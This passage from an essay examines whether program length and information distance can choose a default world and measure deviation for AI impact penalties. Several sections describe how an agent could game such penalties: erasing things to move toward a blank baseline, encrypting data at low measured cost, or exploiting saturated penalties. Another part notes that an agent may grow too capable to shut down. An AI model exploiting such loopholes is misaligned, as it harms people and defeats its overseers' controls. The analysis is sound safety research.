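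The conversion to probabilities also penalizes distance too weakly. S is never much above 1, so exp(−S) is never much below 0.37, and a world with nothing in common with ours gets more than a third of our world's weight. If the candidates were one nearly identical world and a thousand unrelated ones, the unrelated ones would get over 99% of the probability. A weight of 2^(−E), which halves with every bit, would avoid this. The three distances in the example can't serve as a test because they don't come from actual strings.

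Corrêa and de Oliveira's longest example is a lottery that draws five numbers out of 256. Ana's ticket has 71, 43, 66, 87 and 99, and the draw is 71, 43, 66, 87 and 100. They conclude that 252 worlds, one for each possible last number, are equally far from the actual one, though one of the 252 is the actual world, which leaves 251 alternatives. They support this with a calculation that gives each of five numbers a probability of about 20%. But the calculation uses each number's binary label instead of K. It reads the label for 71, 01000111, as the decimal 0.01000111 and puts that into exp(−x). Every label gives a small decimal, so the results are all close to 1 and the five numbers get nearly equal probabilities. They also give the chance of each of the 252 outcomes as 0.004%, when it is 0.4%.

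Distances actually calculated with K would be less even. A program can change the last number by containing the new one, which takes 8 bits plus a fixed overhead. Fewer than 64 programs are shorter than 6 bits, so at least three-quarters of the alternatives need 6 bits or more. Most alternatives are therefore at similar distances, but some may be closer. The change from 100 to 99 might be one of the closer ones, since "subtract one" is a short instruction. Ana's winning world would then be closer than most for a reason unrelated to the lottery.

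The general argument from randomness also fails, because randomness doesn't make all alternatives equally distant. A record of a million coin tosses is about 20 bits away from the same record with one toss reversed, but about a million bits away from a record with fresh results for every toss, even though both alternatives differ from the original only in random events. This helps define a baseline. Under a measure that counts these bits, a default world where coins land as they actually did is closer than one where they land differently, at least when nothing else about the worlds differs.

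Some of the proposal still holds. The distance from the actual world to itself is practically zero. There is always a closest world, because Li and colleagues proved that only finitely many strings lie within any given normalized distance below 1 of a string x, not because of randomness. This doesn't refute Lewis's example of the printed line, since whoever digitizes the line decides how small a difference in length the string can record. Ties remain possible, as Lewis wanted, and bits still provide a common scale for differences. Comparing laws by program length also looks workable if the comparison applies to whole histories and uses a proper distance. The answer to Quine is weaker, because choosing the year 40 BC or 2006 is choosing a context.

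### Dependence on the reference machine

How many features two things share depends on which features are counted. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) connects information distance with Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which can be illustrated with two swans and a duckling. If membership in each possible group of these animals is a feature, any two of them share exactly two features, membership in the group with only those two and in the group with all three. The swans therefore have no more in common with each other than either has with the duckling, unless some features count for more. Program length gives more weight to features with short programs, but which programs are short depends on the reference machine.

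Nelson Goodman's riddle of 1955 shows that a change of vocabulary can reverse which of two claims seems simpler. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) defines "grue" as green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" as the reverse. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue". For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the second claim is simpler, because the first becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". A baseline can go wrong in the same way. In a language with a basic word for "grey until the day the agent was due to start, and pink afterwards", a default world where the cars turn pink by themselves has a shorter description than one where they stay grey.

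In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller made a similar argument about closeness to the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one mistake. A forecast of cold, dry and still weather has three. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, the first forecast is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three mistakes. The second is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is one. Both vocabularies can express the same facts, but they rank the forecasts in opposite orders.

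Information distance resists this argument better than counting mistakes does. A short program translates between Miller's two vocabularies, so changing the vocabulary can alter E by only a few bits beyond a fixed overhead. If two worlds are a trillion bits apart in one vocabulary, they are about a trillion bits apart in the other. This applies the invariance theorem, under which changing the reference machine alters every distance by at most a constant. For a forecast of only three bits, though, that constant is larger than any distance being compared.

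The same is likely to be true of a choice between nearby default worlds. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Distance of the blown-fuse world | Distance of the human-painters world | Odds from a weight that halves per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 40 bits | 60 bits | About a million to one for the fuse |
| Machine B | 70 bits | 50 bits | About a million to one for the painters |

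No distance changes by more than 30 bits between the machines. A translator between two ordinary programming languages would be much longer than that, so the invariance theorem allows the complete reversal. Machine dependence seems to be a more serious problem for choosing a baseline than for measuring very large changes.

In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, a bad choice of machine matters less over time because observations correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the machine adds only a limited number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence. They show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

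Their "dogmatic prior" uses a reference machine that gives a very short program, and so a high prior probability, to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, which can be any computable one, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The agent sees no evidence against this environment while it follows the policy, so it keeps its belief. With one setting of the prior, it stays about 91% sure that any deviation would be punished. It then never deviates as long as it expects following the policy to earn an average reward above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

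A default world has the same problem, because an agent that is switched on never observes the world in which it was off. If a strange account of that world has the shortest description on the reference machine, later evidence may never correct it.

One objection is that only perverse machines have these effects. Leike and Hutter concede that one of their constructions, which makes all of the agent's actions look equally good, is unnatural. It has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime in steps. But they report that attempts to define a natural machine had not succeeded. A more practical response is to test several machines. Armstrong and Levinstein considered comparing the shapes of probability distributions over future worlds, and hoped that the results would be similar under "a wide variety of natural metrics". Designers could likewise rank candidate baselines in several ordinary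 programming languages and rely only on rankings that agree. This would exclude grue-like languages in practice, though close choices such as the fuse and the painters might well remain unsettled.

### Whether the simplest account is the right one

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the shortest account of what happened might still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong found a problem of this kind in inferring people's preferences from their behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains the person's preferences, and a planner p, which turns those preferences into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

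Many divisions fit perfectly. The person might want nothing and follow fixed habits, or might want only to do exactly what they do at each moment. Reversing both the correct p and the correct R also fits, and describes somebody who wants the opposite of what the person really wants but plans so badly that they always act against their own wants. In any language with short programs for operations such as negation, these accounts are at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. They acknowledge that a language could be rigged to give the right answer, for instance by encoding the correct pair as a single 0.

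They also argue, as an informal conjecture, that the correct account is much longer than the shortest one. A correct account has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, so an account of someone's preferences includes judgments that can't be derived from their behavior alone.

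A published reply objects that these arguments show only that the correct account is long. That account could still be the shortest one that generates the behavior, since human behavior is complicated however one explains it. The reply adds that the same reasoning would rule out Occam's razor in physics. One could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens, or as a starting state that contains the whole history plus a law that does nothing. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

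The reply weakens the conjecture, but it is less effective against the reversed pair. That pair is only a few bits longer, and the choice of machine can change the total by thousands of bits. The comparison with physics also matters for default worlds, because both odd descriptions reproduce actual history but give useless counterfactuals. If the law lists every event, removing the agent from the starting state changes nothing. If the starting state contains the whole history, deleting the agent from it still leaves the cars pink. Either way, the agent's measured impact is close to zero.

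Physics may be the easier case, because there is good reason to think that the world has laws that stay the same for different starting states, and much less reason to think that people have a single reward function in their heads. A designer could therefore insist on laws that work for many starting states. This seems sensible, but it is an extra requirement that the shortest program for one history won't automatically meet.

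### What a computer can calculate

No program can calculate K(x) for every string x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

A computer can still approach K(x) from above. It runs all possible programs in parallel, a step at a time, and keeps the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate can only fall, but there is no general way to know when it has reached K(x). The same procedure works for E. An impact penalty based on these estimates would err on the high side, but by different amounts for different worlds, so it could rank worlds in the wrong order. The agent could also lower its measured impact just by searching for a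 shorter description of the damage.

The normalized distance is harder to approximate because it is a ratio. Estimates of its numerator and denominator only fall, but their ratio can rise or fall. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, proved that no procedure with estimates that only fall can guarantee an error below (log n)/n for strings of n bits. They also proved a much stronger limit for procedures with estimates that only rise. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, extended the stronger limit to both kinds, showing that neither can guarantee an error smaller than one half. Always answering "one half" does about as well, since the distance lies between 0 and 1. Procedures whose estimates can move both ways eventually reach the right value, but for some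 pairs of long strings they must change direction very many times. Corrêa and de Oliveira acknowledge that K is uncomputable and regard their metric as a theoretical tool. But S is a normalized distance, so these stronger limits apply to it too.

Researchers use ordinary file compressors instead. If C(x) is the size of the compressed file x, and xy is the two files joined together, the normalized compression distance is:

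NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

If y repeats much of x, the compressor needs little extra space for y, so the distance is small. Li and colleagues applied the method to the complete mitochondrial DNA of 20 mammals, each about 17,000 bases long. Biologists disagreed about which two of three groups were most closely related: rodents, primates, and the group that includes cats, horses and whales. The method put primates with the last group, which matches the accepted view. A one-way measure based on K(x|y) misplaced a marsupial, a small practical reason to prefer the two-way distance. The method also used translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to sort 52 languages into largely accepted families.

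The ideal distance does not depend on any fixed set of features, which *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) presents as an advantage, but a real compressor recognizes only certain patterns. The DNA experiment used GenCompress, a compressor for genetic sequences. Li and colleagues point out that a program of perhaps 10,000 bits could generate the first 10^23 binary digits of π, but no standard compressor would shorten them noticeably. They add that nobody can determine in general how far a compressor's result exceeds K(x). A compressor can miss even exact repetition. Because gzip detects repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, two identical copies of a random one-megabyte file get a distance of about 1, the value for files with nothing in common.

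A compressor's limitations can occasionally help an impact penalty. If an agent encrypts the world's files with a short key, the information distance between the old and new files is small, but the distance computed with gzip is near 1 because gzip can't detect their similarity. The gzip result is much closer to how the files' owners would see the change. However, gzip would also count a harmless conversion of every file to another format as an enormous change, so someone would have to specify which of the two changes matters.

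## Choosing the default world by shortest description

A small invented world shows what happens when we choose the baseline by program length. Each state is a string of a million bits, and a history is a million states in a row. A short deterministic law sets each bit according to a few nearby bits in the previous state. One bit, the power bit, is 1 when the agent is on, and in the actual history it is 1 at every step. The default world has to make the antecedent "the agent's power bit is 0 at some step" true, and a huge number of histories do that.

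A designer who asked only for the simplest world without the agent would get an empty one, consisting entirely of zeros, because a program can print that with one instruction. It seems more promising to choose the agent-free history that the shortest program can produce *from the actual history*, that is, to minimize K(candidate | actual history). Corrêa and de Oliveira have much the same idea when they count two worlds as similar if turning one into the other takes little effort.

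### Four candidate worlds

The program usually has to specify when it changes something and what it changes. A million is about 2^20, so naming a step takes about 20 bits, and naming a bit within a state takes about 20 more. Here are four candidates:

| Default world | What the program does | Length beyond a fixed overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Sets the power bit to 0 at one step and lets the law run on | About 40 bits |
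| Rejoin | Sets the power bit to 0 at one step and copies the actual history everywhere else | About 40 bits |
| Rewrite | Sets the power bit to 0 at one step and runs the law both forward and backward from there (this needs a reversible law) | About 40 bits |
| Blank | Copies the actual history up to one step and fills the rest with zeros | About 20 bits |

The overhead covers the instructions themselves, and its size depends on the reference machine. It is a little larger for the flip and rewrite worlds because their programs need the law, which they can contain or work out from the actual history.

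A designer would want the flip world because it keeps the past, breaks the law only once, and changes everything that depended on the agent accordingly. But the rejoin world takes no more bits to describe, and it revives Fine's objection about Nixon and the button. Measured against the rejoin world, the agent's entire effect is one bit out of a trillion. Comparing whole histories doesn't avoid this problem. A program should need extra bits for any exception to the law, but here it needs hardly any, because it has already named the step and can copy the rest from its input.

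Like Lewis's no-miracle world, the rewrite world follows the law throughout but has a different past from the actual world. The agent would get a penalty for differences that began long before it did anything.

The blank world is the nearest of the four, even though it is an absurd default. If weights halve with every extra bit of description, it outweighs the flip world by about a million to one. It would also be a dangerous baseline, because every bit the agent erased would bring the actual world closer to the default, and the agent could therefore lower its penalty by destroying things.

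The blank world has the shortest description because a crude edit is easier to describe than a precise one. Loew (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, raises a similar question about a girl called Suzy who throws a stone at a window. In the closest state where she doesn't throw it, does empty space replace everything in the region of the throw, or is Suzy still there doing something else? The empty space probably takes a shorter program. A program can clear a region once it has the boundaries, but to keep Suzy it has to describe what she does instead. Corrêa and de Oliveira's method compares all computable worlds, including those with holes in them, and they admit that this breadth may make it too general.

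Information distance also counts the program that turns the blank world back into the actual one, but this doesn't help when the worlds are whole histories. The blank world still contains the actual states from before the erasure, so a short program can take the last of them and run the law forward to recover everything that followed. That program is only as long as the overhead, so the distance stays at about 20 bits. The other three distances stay at about 40 bits. The exception is a world that is blank from its first state, where the program to recover the actual world is about a million bits long.

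Program length also doesn't depend on the direction of time. If the law is reversible, a program can set the power bit to 0 at one step, keep the actual future, and run the law backward to generate a new past. This takes about 40 bits, the same as the flip world. Elga's world of the un-rotting egg has the same structure.

### Steps with short names

Naming a step typically takes twenty bits, but some steps take fewer. Step 524,288 is 2^19, so a program can specify it with the exponent, which takes about 5 bits, and a short instruction. A step without such a pattern, say 611,953, takes about 20. The flip world that departs from actual history at step 524,288 is therefore up to 15 bits closer than the one that departs at step 611,953, and could get about 30,000 times the weight, though nothing about the agent or its effects justifies the difference. Very few steps get a large advantage, because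 fewer than 1,024 of the million can have names shorter than ten bits.

The first and last steps have the shortest descriptions. Flipping the power bit at the first step may change almost all of history, while flipping it at the last step gives a default world that differs from the actual one by a single bit. One of the nearest worlds by information distance keeps the first state and is blank from then on, because its program doesn't have to specify an arbitrary step or bit.

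Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* argues that both "the most" and "similar" cause structural problems in the phrase "the most similar". Both cause problems here too. Asking for the *most* similar world means preferring step 524,288 because of a few bits of arithmetic, and measuring *similarity* by program length ranks the blank world ahead of the flip world.

The antecedent "the agent is off at some step" is already true of any real agent, because it was off before anyone built it. The nearest world where the antecedent holds is therefore the actual one, so designers would have to name a time. But if the antecedent names both the step and the bit, a program that takes the antecedent as a further input can read them from there, and the program for each of the four worlds then needs only the overhead length. Program length gives no reason to choose among them, except for any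 small differences the reference machine creates.

### Adding rules

Suppose the designers require the law to hold everywhere except at the edit. This excludes the rejoin world, which has to break the law a second time to get back to actual history. It allows the rewrite world, which never breaks the law, and a version of the blank world. A program that sets every bit to zero at one step and runs the law from there is still about 20 bits long, and under many simple laws a row of zeros stays a row of zeros.

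A second rule could exclude the rewrite world by holding the past fixed. It would be more satisfying if simplicity excluded that world on its own, and two proposals might achieve this. The philosopher David Albert, whose view Loew discusses, adds a law of nature called the past hypothesis, under which the universe began in a simple, compact, very low-entropy condition. Most lawful ways of changing the present would then leave the recorded past unchanged. For example, if somebody has photographs and credit card receipts from a trip to Paris, the trip would almost certainly still have happened had they decided differently today.

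The past hypothesis holds past events fixed under different present choices only if those events have left records. In an example that Loew attributes to Elga, every trace of Atlantis has dissolved into microscopic noise, and whether Atlantis existed may then depend on whether someone snaps their fingers now. Albert replies that nobody could use this influence, because nobody could know which choice leads to which past. That seems a good answer to a question about control, but an impact penalty would count Atlantis as a difference whether or not the agent could have known.

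The other proposal comes from Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*. They postulate that knowing a system's initial state doesn't help shorten the description of its law, or vice versa. From this they prove that under a one-to-one law the final state can't be less complex than the initial state, apart from a constant. They illustrate this with a grid of cells in which particles start in a neat block in one corner and spread out. The reverse process, in which scattered particles gather into a block, would need a starting state tailored to the law.

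A rewrite world tends to have a tailored start of this kind. If the actual world began in an orderly state, running the law backward from the flipped bit usually leads to a disorderly start, from which the world becomes more orderly until the step of the flip. The postulate counts against such a start, but only weakly, because a program needs only about 40 bits to generate it from the orderly start. The program specifies the step and the bit, runs the law forward to that step, flips the bit and runs the law back. If the actual world began in a patternless state, the rewrite world's start is also patternless, so nothing about it looks suspicious. Designers would do better to hold the past fixed by a direct rule.

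That rule has its own problem when the antecedent doesn't specify a time. In an example discussed in *The coat problem*, John leaves his coat at a restaurant and nobody steals it. There were two equally good chances for a thief, at 1:00 and at 1:30, and the later thief would have sold the coat to a pawnbroker named Fence. If closeness means departing from actual history as late as possible, it follows that Fence would have bought the coat had someone stolen it, but nothing about the two possible thefts supports that conclusion. In the toy world, the same rule picks the history where the agent loses power at the last step, so the agent's measured impact is almost zero.

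The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who discussed the coat example, wrote of "a latest admissible fork" between the two histories. A reader of a blog post by Wolfgang Schwarz took the phrase to allow either theft, which would leave a tie. A designer can handle a tie by giving each time a stated weight, or avoid one by fixing the fork at the time the agent started.

The blank world is still a candidate, but designers could exclude it by counting exceptions to the law instead of measuring the length of the program that describes them. The flip world has one exception. The blank world has about half a million, if half the bits would otherwise have been 1, although a single short instruction covers them all. The rejoin world has a few, because each bit that depends on the power bit has to keep its value despite the change. The rewrite world has none, so this method still needs the rule about the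 past.

But the number of exceptions depends on the notation, like the number of mistakes in Miller's weather forecasts. Suppose somebody replaces each bit of a state with a record of whether the number of ones up to that point is odd or even. Flipping one bit of the original state then changes every entry from that point on, so one exception can become a million. Someone therefore has to choose which variables to use when counting exceptions.

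In the toy world, exactly one history is left if the antecedent names the step, the past stays fixed, only the power bit changes and the law holds afterwards. These added rules therefore determine the baseline without any measure of simplicity. They amount to a recipe by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall that Loew adopts: take the actual state at the relevant time, make localized changes just sufficient to remove the event, and run the laws forward. Lewis's time-directed analysis is very similar. Simplicity might still help at an earlier stage, when inferring the law from a record of what happened.

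### Changing one mechanism

The best case for simplicity comes from research on causal inference. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, wanted to infer causes from single objects, such as two similar texts, without needing statistics from many samples. They write each object as a string x_j and suppose that a short program q_j computes it from the object's direct causes, pa_j, and an additional input, n_j:

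x_j = q_j(pa_j, n_j)

The additional inputs have no information in common. It follows that, up to a constant, the complexity of all the objects together is a sum with one term for each object:

K(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ K(x_j | pa_j*)

Here pa_j* is the shortest description of the direct causes. So the shortest account of the whole lists how each thing came from its own causes. If two objects share a lot of information, they must have a common past. Simple similarities are only weak evidence of one, however. If two people write down the same thousand binary digits of π, they could have chosen them independently, even though such a long match would usually suggest that they had communicated.

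Janzing and Schölkopf apply the same principle to the mechanisms themselves. In one example, a variable X with two values shifts a bell curve of Y-values to the left or right, so the distribution of Y has two humps. If Y caused X instead, the curve that gives the probability of each X-value would need a position and slope that exactly fit the humps. If the curve and the humps were independent, describing them would take six parameters, but the actual pattern needs only three. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject the hypothesis that Y causes X. In their view, such a fit needs its own explanation, for instance that the same engineer designed both parts.

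The principle that mechanisms are independent gives a reason to describe changes one at a time, although the work it comes from doesn't discuss default worlds. If mechanisms are independent, a million of them would not all fail at step 611,953 without a common cause. Suppose that each bit at each step has its own mechanism, and that a description has to list every altered mechanism separately, at about 40 bits each. The flip world has one alteration and still takes 40 bits. If three bits depend on the power bit, the rejoin world has four alterations and takes 160. The blank world has about half a million, so its description grows from 20 bits to about 20 million. The rewrite world changes bits of the starting state. If the law mixes things thoroughly, about half a million of these will differ, and listing them takes millions of bits. The flip world is now the nearest, without a special rule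 about the past.

This approach also works if people try to turn the agent back on. In the flip world, operators might notice the failure and switch the agent on again. Suppose they try every thousand steps. Keeping the agent off by separate exceptions could take a thousand of them, or 40,000 bits. Replacing the rule for the power bit with "stay 0 from this step on", which is an intervention in Pearl's sense, takes about 40 bits and covers every attempt. Program length therefore helps here by allowing a short description of a world where nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. Under Lewis's ranking, such a world seemed to need a long run of inexplicably blown fuses. The additional inputs also stay the same, so coins that the agent didn't affect land the same way.

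More recent work supports the idea that such changes add little to the description length. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) uses the same postulates to show that other mechanisms don't help compress an object further once its direct causes and its own mechanism are known. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, study data from several environments that share most of their mechanisms. A model can save space by storing each mechanism once and noting where it applies. One of their experiments has ten environments and 18 possible mechanisms. Choosing a mechanism separately for each environment takes about 42 bits. Their formula gives about 18 bits if only two mechanisms are in use, but with seven there is no saving. Sharing mechanisms saves the most in cases like a default world that differs from the actual one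 in a single mechanism.

However, Janzing and Schölkopf assume that someone has already specified the background information and how to translate real objects into strings. The direction of the causal arrows is another problem. Alexander Marx and Jilles Vreeken point out in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) that the sum formula can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences without the extra postulate about independent mechanisms. In an example from the forum post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a man may have joined a brawl because he belonged to a gang, or the brawl may have been his initiation into it. Removing the brawl leaves him in the gang in the first case but not in the second.

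The choice of variables can even give the blank world a short description again. If the causal graph includes a variable for "everything vanishes", with arrows to all million bits, then blanking the world changes one mechanism and takes about 20 bits to describe. Few people would draw such a graph, but that is because they already know which variables are sensible.

Liang and colleagues also question the postulate that mechanisms share no information. Suppose X varies randomly by a certain amount, and Y equals X plus noise of the same size. The two mechanisms have a number in common, so the postulate rules out the hypothesis that X causes Y, even if it is true. Their own method selects the program that compresses the data best, and its result depends on the coding machine. One machine they describe stores every model as a table of the same size, so it does not favor causal structure. Liang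 and colleagues call the preference among theories of causality "fundamentally subjective". They also recommend Pearl's approach over their own when scientists have data from controlled experiments.

A deployed AI system is unlikely to have a single power bit. It may run as thousands of copies on many servers, and because the copies share the same code, its mechanisms are far from independent. Turning every copy off is one change if the graph has a variable for the decision to deploy the system, but thousands of changes if it only has a variable for each server. In the second graph, the nearest world without a particular copy still contains all the others, which may do the same work.

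## Measuring how far the world has moved

Suppose the designers have settled on a default world, perhaps by changing one mechanism and letting everything else follow. They still need a deviation measure. We can test program length for this job on a single state made of a million patternless bits. The table gives the program lengths for several changes to that state, leaving out a fixed overhead:

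| Change to the default state | Default to actual | Actual back to default | Information distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1,000 randomly chosen bits | 11,400 bits | 11,400 bits | 11,400 bits |
| Flip every bit | Overhead only | Overhead only | Overhead only |
| Scramble with a 128-bit key | 128 bits | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| Erase everything (all zeros) | 20 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

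There are about 2^11,400 ways to pick 1,000 bits out of a million, so a program needs about 11,400 bits to specify which ones changed. (Listing each bit's position separately would take 20,000 bits, but that would also record an order, which doesn't matter.) A program can use the same list to change them back. To scramble the state, a program stretches the key into a million random-looking bits and flips every bit of the state that lines up with a 1. Running it again restores the original.

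Because information distance uses the longer of the two programs, a state that has been erased or overwritten with fresh random bits is about as far away as any state can be. The scrambled state, however, counts as very near. If the bits are a hospital's records, encrypting them and throwing away the key loses all of them, yet this scores about ninety times lower than getting 1,000 digits wrong, which is a serious nuisance but a much smaller loss. Flipping every bit also counts as near, which is reasonable for a photograph and its negative but not for the open and closed valves in a chemical plant.

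Even for erasure, the distance depends only on how much information is lost. If the agent erases one block of 10,000 bits, the score is about 10,000, less than for the 1,000 scattered flips. If the state contains a copy of the block elsewhere, the score is close to zero. That makes sense for files, but it also means that if an archive held a complete scan of a city, an agent could flatten the city and still score close to zero, because a short program could recover the old state from the scan.

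### Short plans with vast effects

In the toy world where one bit switches the agent on, the history without the agent is about 40 bits away from actual history. That distance is the same whether the agent paints one car or dismantles the planet, since in both cases a program can copy the default history up to the step where the two histories diverge, switch the agent on and run the law from there. A similar program turns actual history back into the default. This closeness made the default history attractive as a baseline, but it also makes program length useless for measuring impact against it, because every plan gets the same penalty.

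Comparing single states at a late date helps only if the law destroys information. If the law is reversible, a program can take the late state, run the law back to when the agent started, change the power bit and run it forward again. The known basic laws of physics are reversible, leaving quantum randomness aside. When a library burns down, the exact state of the ash, smoke and escaping light still determines what the books said. With unlimited computing time, a short program could reconstruct the books from that state, so erasure in the real world could also count as a small change.

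### Chaos and saturated penalties

One fix is to limit how long the programs may run, so they don't have time to reconstruct a library from its smoke or replay history with the agent switched off. But then even trivial acts produce enormous distances. If the agent boils a kettle, the disturbance spreads and grows until almost every molecule in the atmosphere is in a different place. No short, fast program is likely to compute one arrangement from the other. The atmosphere has about 10^44 molecules, so even at one bit per molecule the distance is about 10^44 bits. All the data on the world's computers come to less than 10^26 bits, so after boiling the kettle, the agent could erase all of that data without noticeably increasing the distance.

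In Arbital's entry on low impact, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that a penalty already at its maximum no longer affects which action the agent chooses. For example, an agent that will rearrange the weather whatever it does incurs no extra penalty for rearranging it usefully, such as by striking a target with lightning.

If R in the formula U = u − μR has the same value for every plan except doing nothing, the agent compares those plans by u alone. Depending on μ, it either does nothing or takes the plan with the highest u, which may be the one with self-replicating nanomachines.

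The failure may also come late, when an agent trained with a crude model of the world learns that each of its actions affects everything. Yudkowsky warns that by then the agent may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

### Separating structure from noise

A time limit doesn't solve the encryption problem either, because encryption is fast. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that random-looking output from a k-bit key still has a time-limited Kolmogorov complexity of about k bits, since the program can contain the key. They propose using time-bounded entropy instead. This is the average number of extra bits needed to pick out the actual output, given a fast program that describes the possible outputs and was chosen before anyone drew the key. They prove that this average is close to n for a secure generator with n bits of output. By this standard,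 a scrambled archive is about as far from the original as a random one, which matches how its owners would see it.

But rearranged weather also has high time-bounded entropy, so the kettle remains a problem. Finzi and colleagues measure structure separately, as the length of the best fast program itself, which they call epiplexity. The epiplexity of a secure generator's output is almost constant, however long the output is. A penalty on lost epiplexity could therefore exclude the moving air and still count an archive turning into noise. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, which suits its intended use, choosing training data. If an agent replaced every novel with a different novel of equal richness, no epiplexity would be lost.

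Logical depth, which Charles Bennett proposed in the 1980s, uses running time in another way. The depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A blank string is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A random string is also shallow, since its shortest program more or less contains it. Genomes are presumably deep, because a short program that produces them might have to rerun much of evolution. A penalty on lost depth would therefore be large if an AI sterilised the Earth and small if it only rearranged the air.

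It would be close to zero for all four changes in the table, though, because the million bits are shallow before and after each change. Encrypting a deep world with a short key also leaves its depth about the same, since the shortest program for the result can produce the original world and then encrypt it. And a planet of computers working through mathematical puzzles might be deeper than a planet of people.

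Andrei Kolmogorov suggested a third approach in 1973, with descriptions in two parts. The first part describes a set S that contains the string x, and the second picks x out of that set. His structure function gives the shortest possible second part when the first has at most k bits:

h_x(k) = min{log |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ k}

A string of a million bits with exactly 1,000 ones in random places can be described in two parts. The first part takes about 30 bits to specify the set of all million-bit strings with 1,000 ones, and the second takes about 11,400 bits to give the places of the ones. Using more bits to specify a smaller set shortens the second part by the same number, so the total length stays the same. According to *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, the simplest set that gives this total length contains all the meaningful information in the string, and any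 further detail describes noise. A deviation measure could compare only the first parts of two worlds' descriptions and leave out the position of each air molecule.

Unfortunately, the first part is almost always trivial. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, explains that for nearly every string x, some very simple set does as well as any other. To build such a set, run all programs up to a certain length in parallel, stop at a convenient point, and list their outputs. The list is easy to describe and will usually contain x, and picking x from it takes about as many bits as x's shortest program. The exceptions are strings that contain a lot of information about which programs eventually stop. Under a postulate of Leonid Levin's, no such strings exist in nature. Epstein concludes that separating structure from noise requires substantially restricting the permitted models.

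*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, by Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, measures how similar two images are by describing them with sentences instead of programs. The method finds the best descriptions of each image at each length and tests how well they fit the other image. For pictures of a small Fiat and a Ferrari, "Italian car brand" fits both equally well. The fit differs only when the descriptions are long enough to name the model. The more detail it takes to tell two images apart, the more similar they are. On a benchmark of human judgments of image similarity, the method's error was about a third lower than that of CLIP, a widely used image model.

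The same approach might work for worlds. A short description would distinguish an Earth without people from ours, but no description of reasonable length would include the positions of air molecules. The approach would be less reliable for a change that starts small, such as the release of a slow-acting virus.

However, the distance depends heavily on the language used for the descriptions. Achille and colleagues prove that if the descriptions can be too expressive, as general programs are, all images have the same structure and the distance between any two is zero. Their results also change with the instructions to the model. A pointillist painting of Notre-Dame is closer to a photograph of the cathedral when the model is told to describe content, but closer to a pointillist picture of a boat when it is told to describe style. Ordinary language is probably better than programs for measuring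 impact because people developed it to talk about what concerns them, so it already contains some of their values.

### Billions of large-scale variables

Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities to deal with chaos. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by one vote. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because any number of minor events could have swung such a close election. Their test is whether the breakfast made Alice's victory more likely, as judged beforehand.

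They therefore compare two probability distributions over worlds, one given that the AI is on (X) and one given that it is off (¬X). The off case comes from a noisy wire that occasionally fails to deliver the starting signal. The standard way to compare distributions is Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(w|¬X) log [P(w|¬X) / P(w|X)], where the sum runs over all worlds w

The AI is off in every world that has a positive probability given ¬X. Given X, each of those worlds has probability zero, so the formula divides by zero and D is infinite. This would be true even if the AI did nothing after being turned on. Some alternatives have an upper limit, but that may not help. Jensen–Shannon divergence, for instance, is one bit for any two distributions with no worlds in common, so this penalty too would always be at its maximum.

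The remedy is coarse-graining, which means ignoring most of the differences between worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing each world by a list of large-scale variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. There would be millions or billions of these. Two worlds count as the same if all their values agree. If V_w is the list of values for world w, the impact is:

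R = max |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|, where the maximum is over all worlds w

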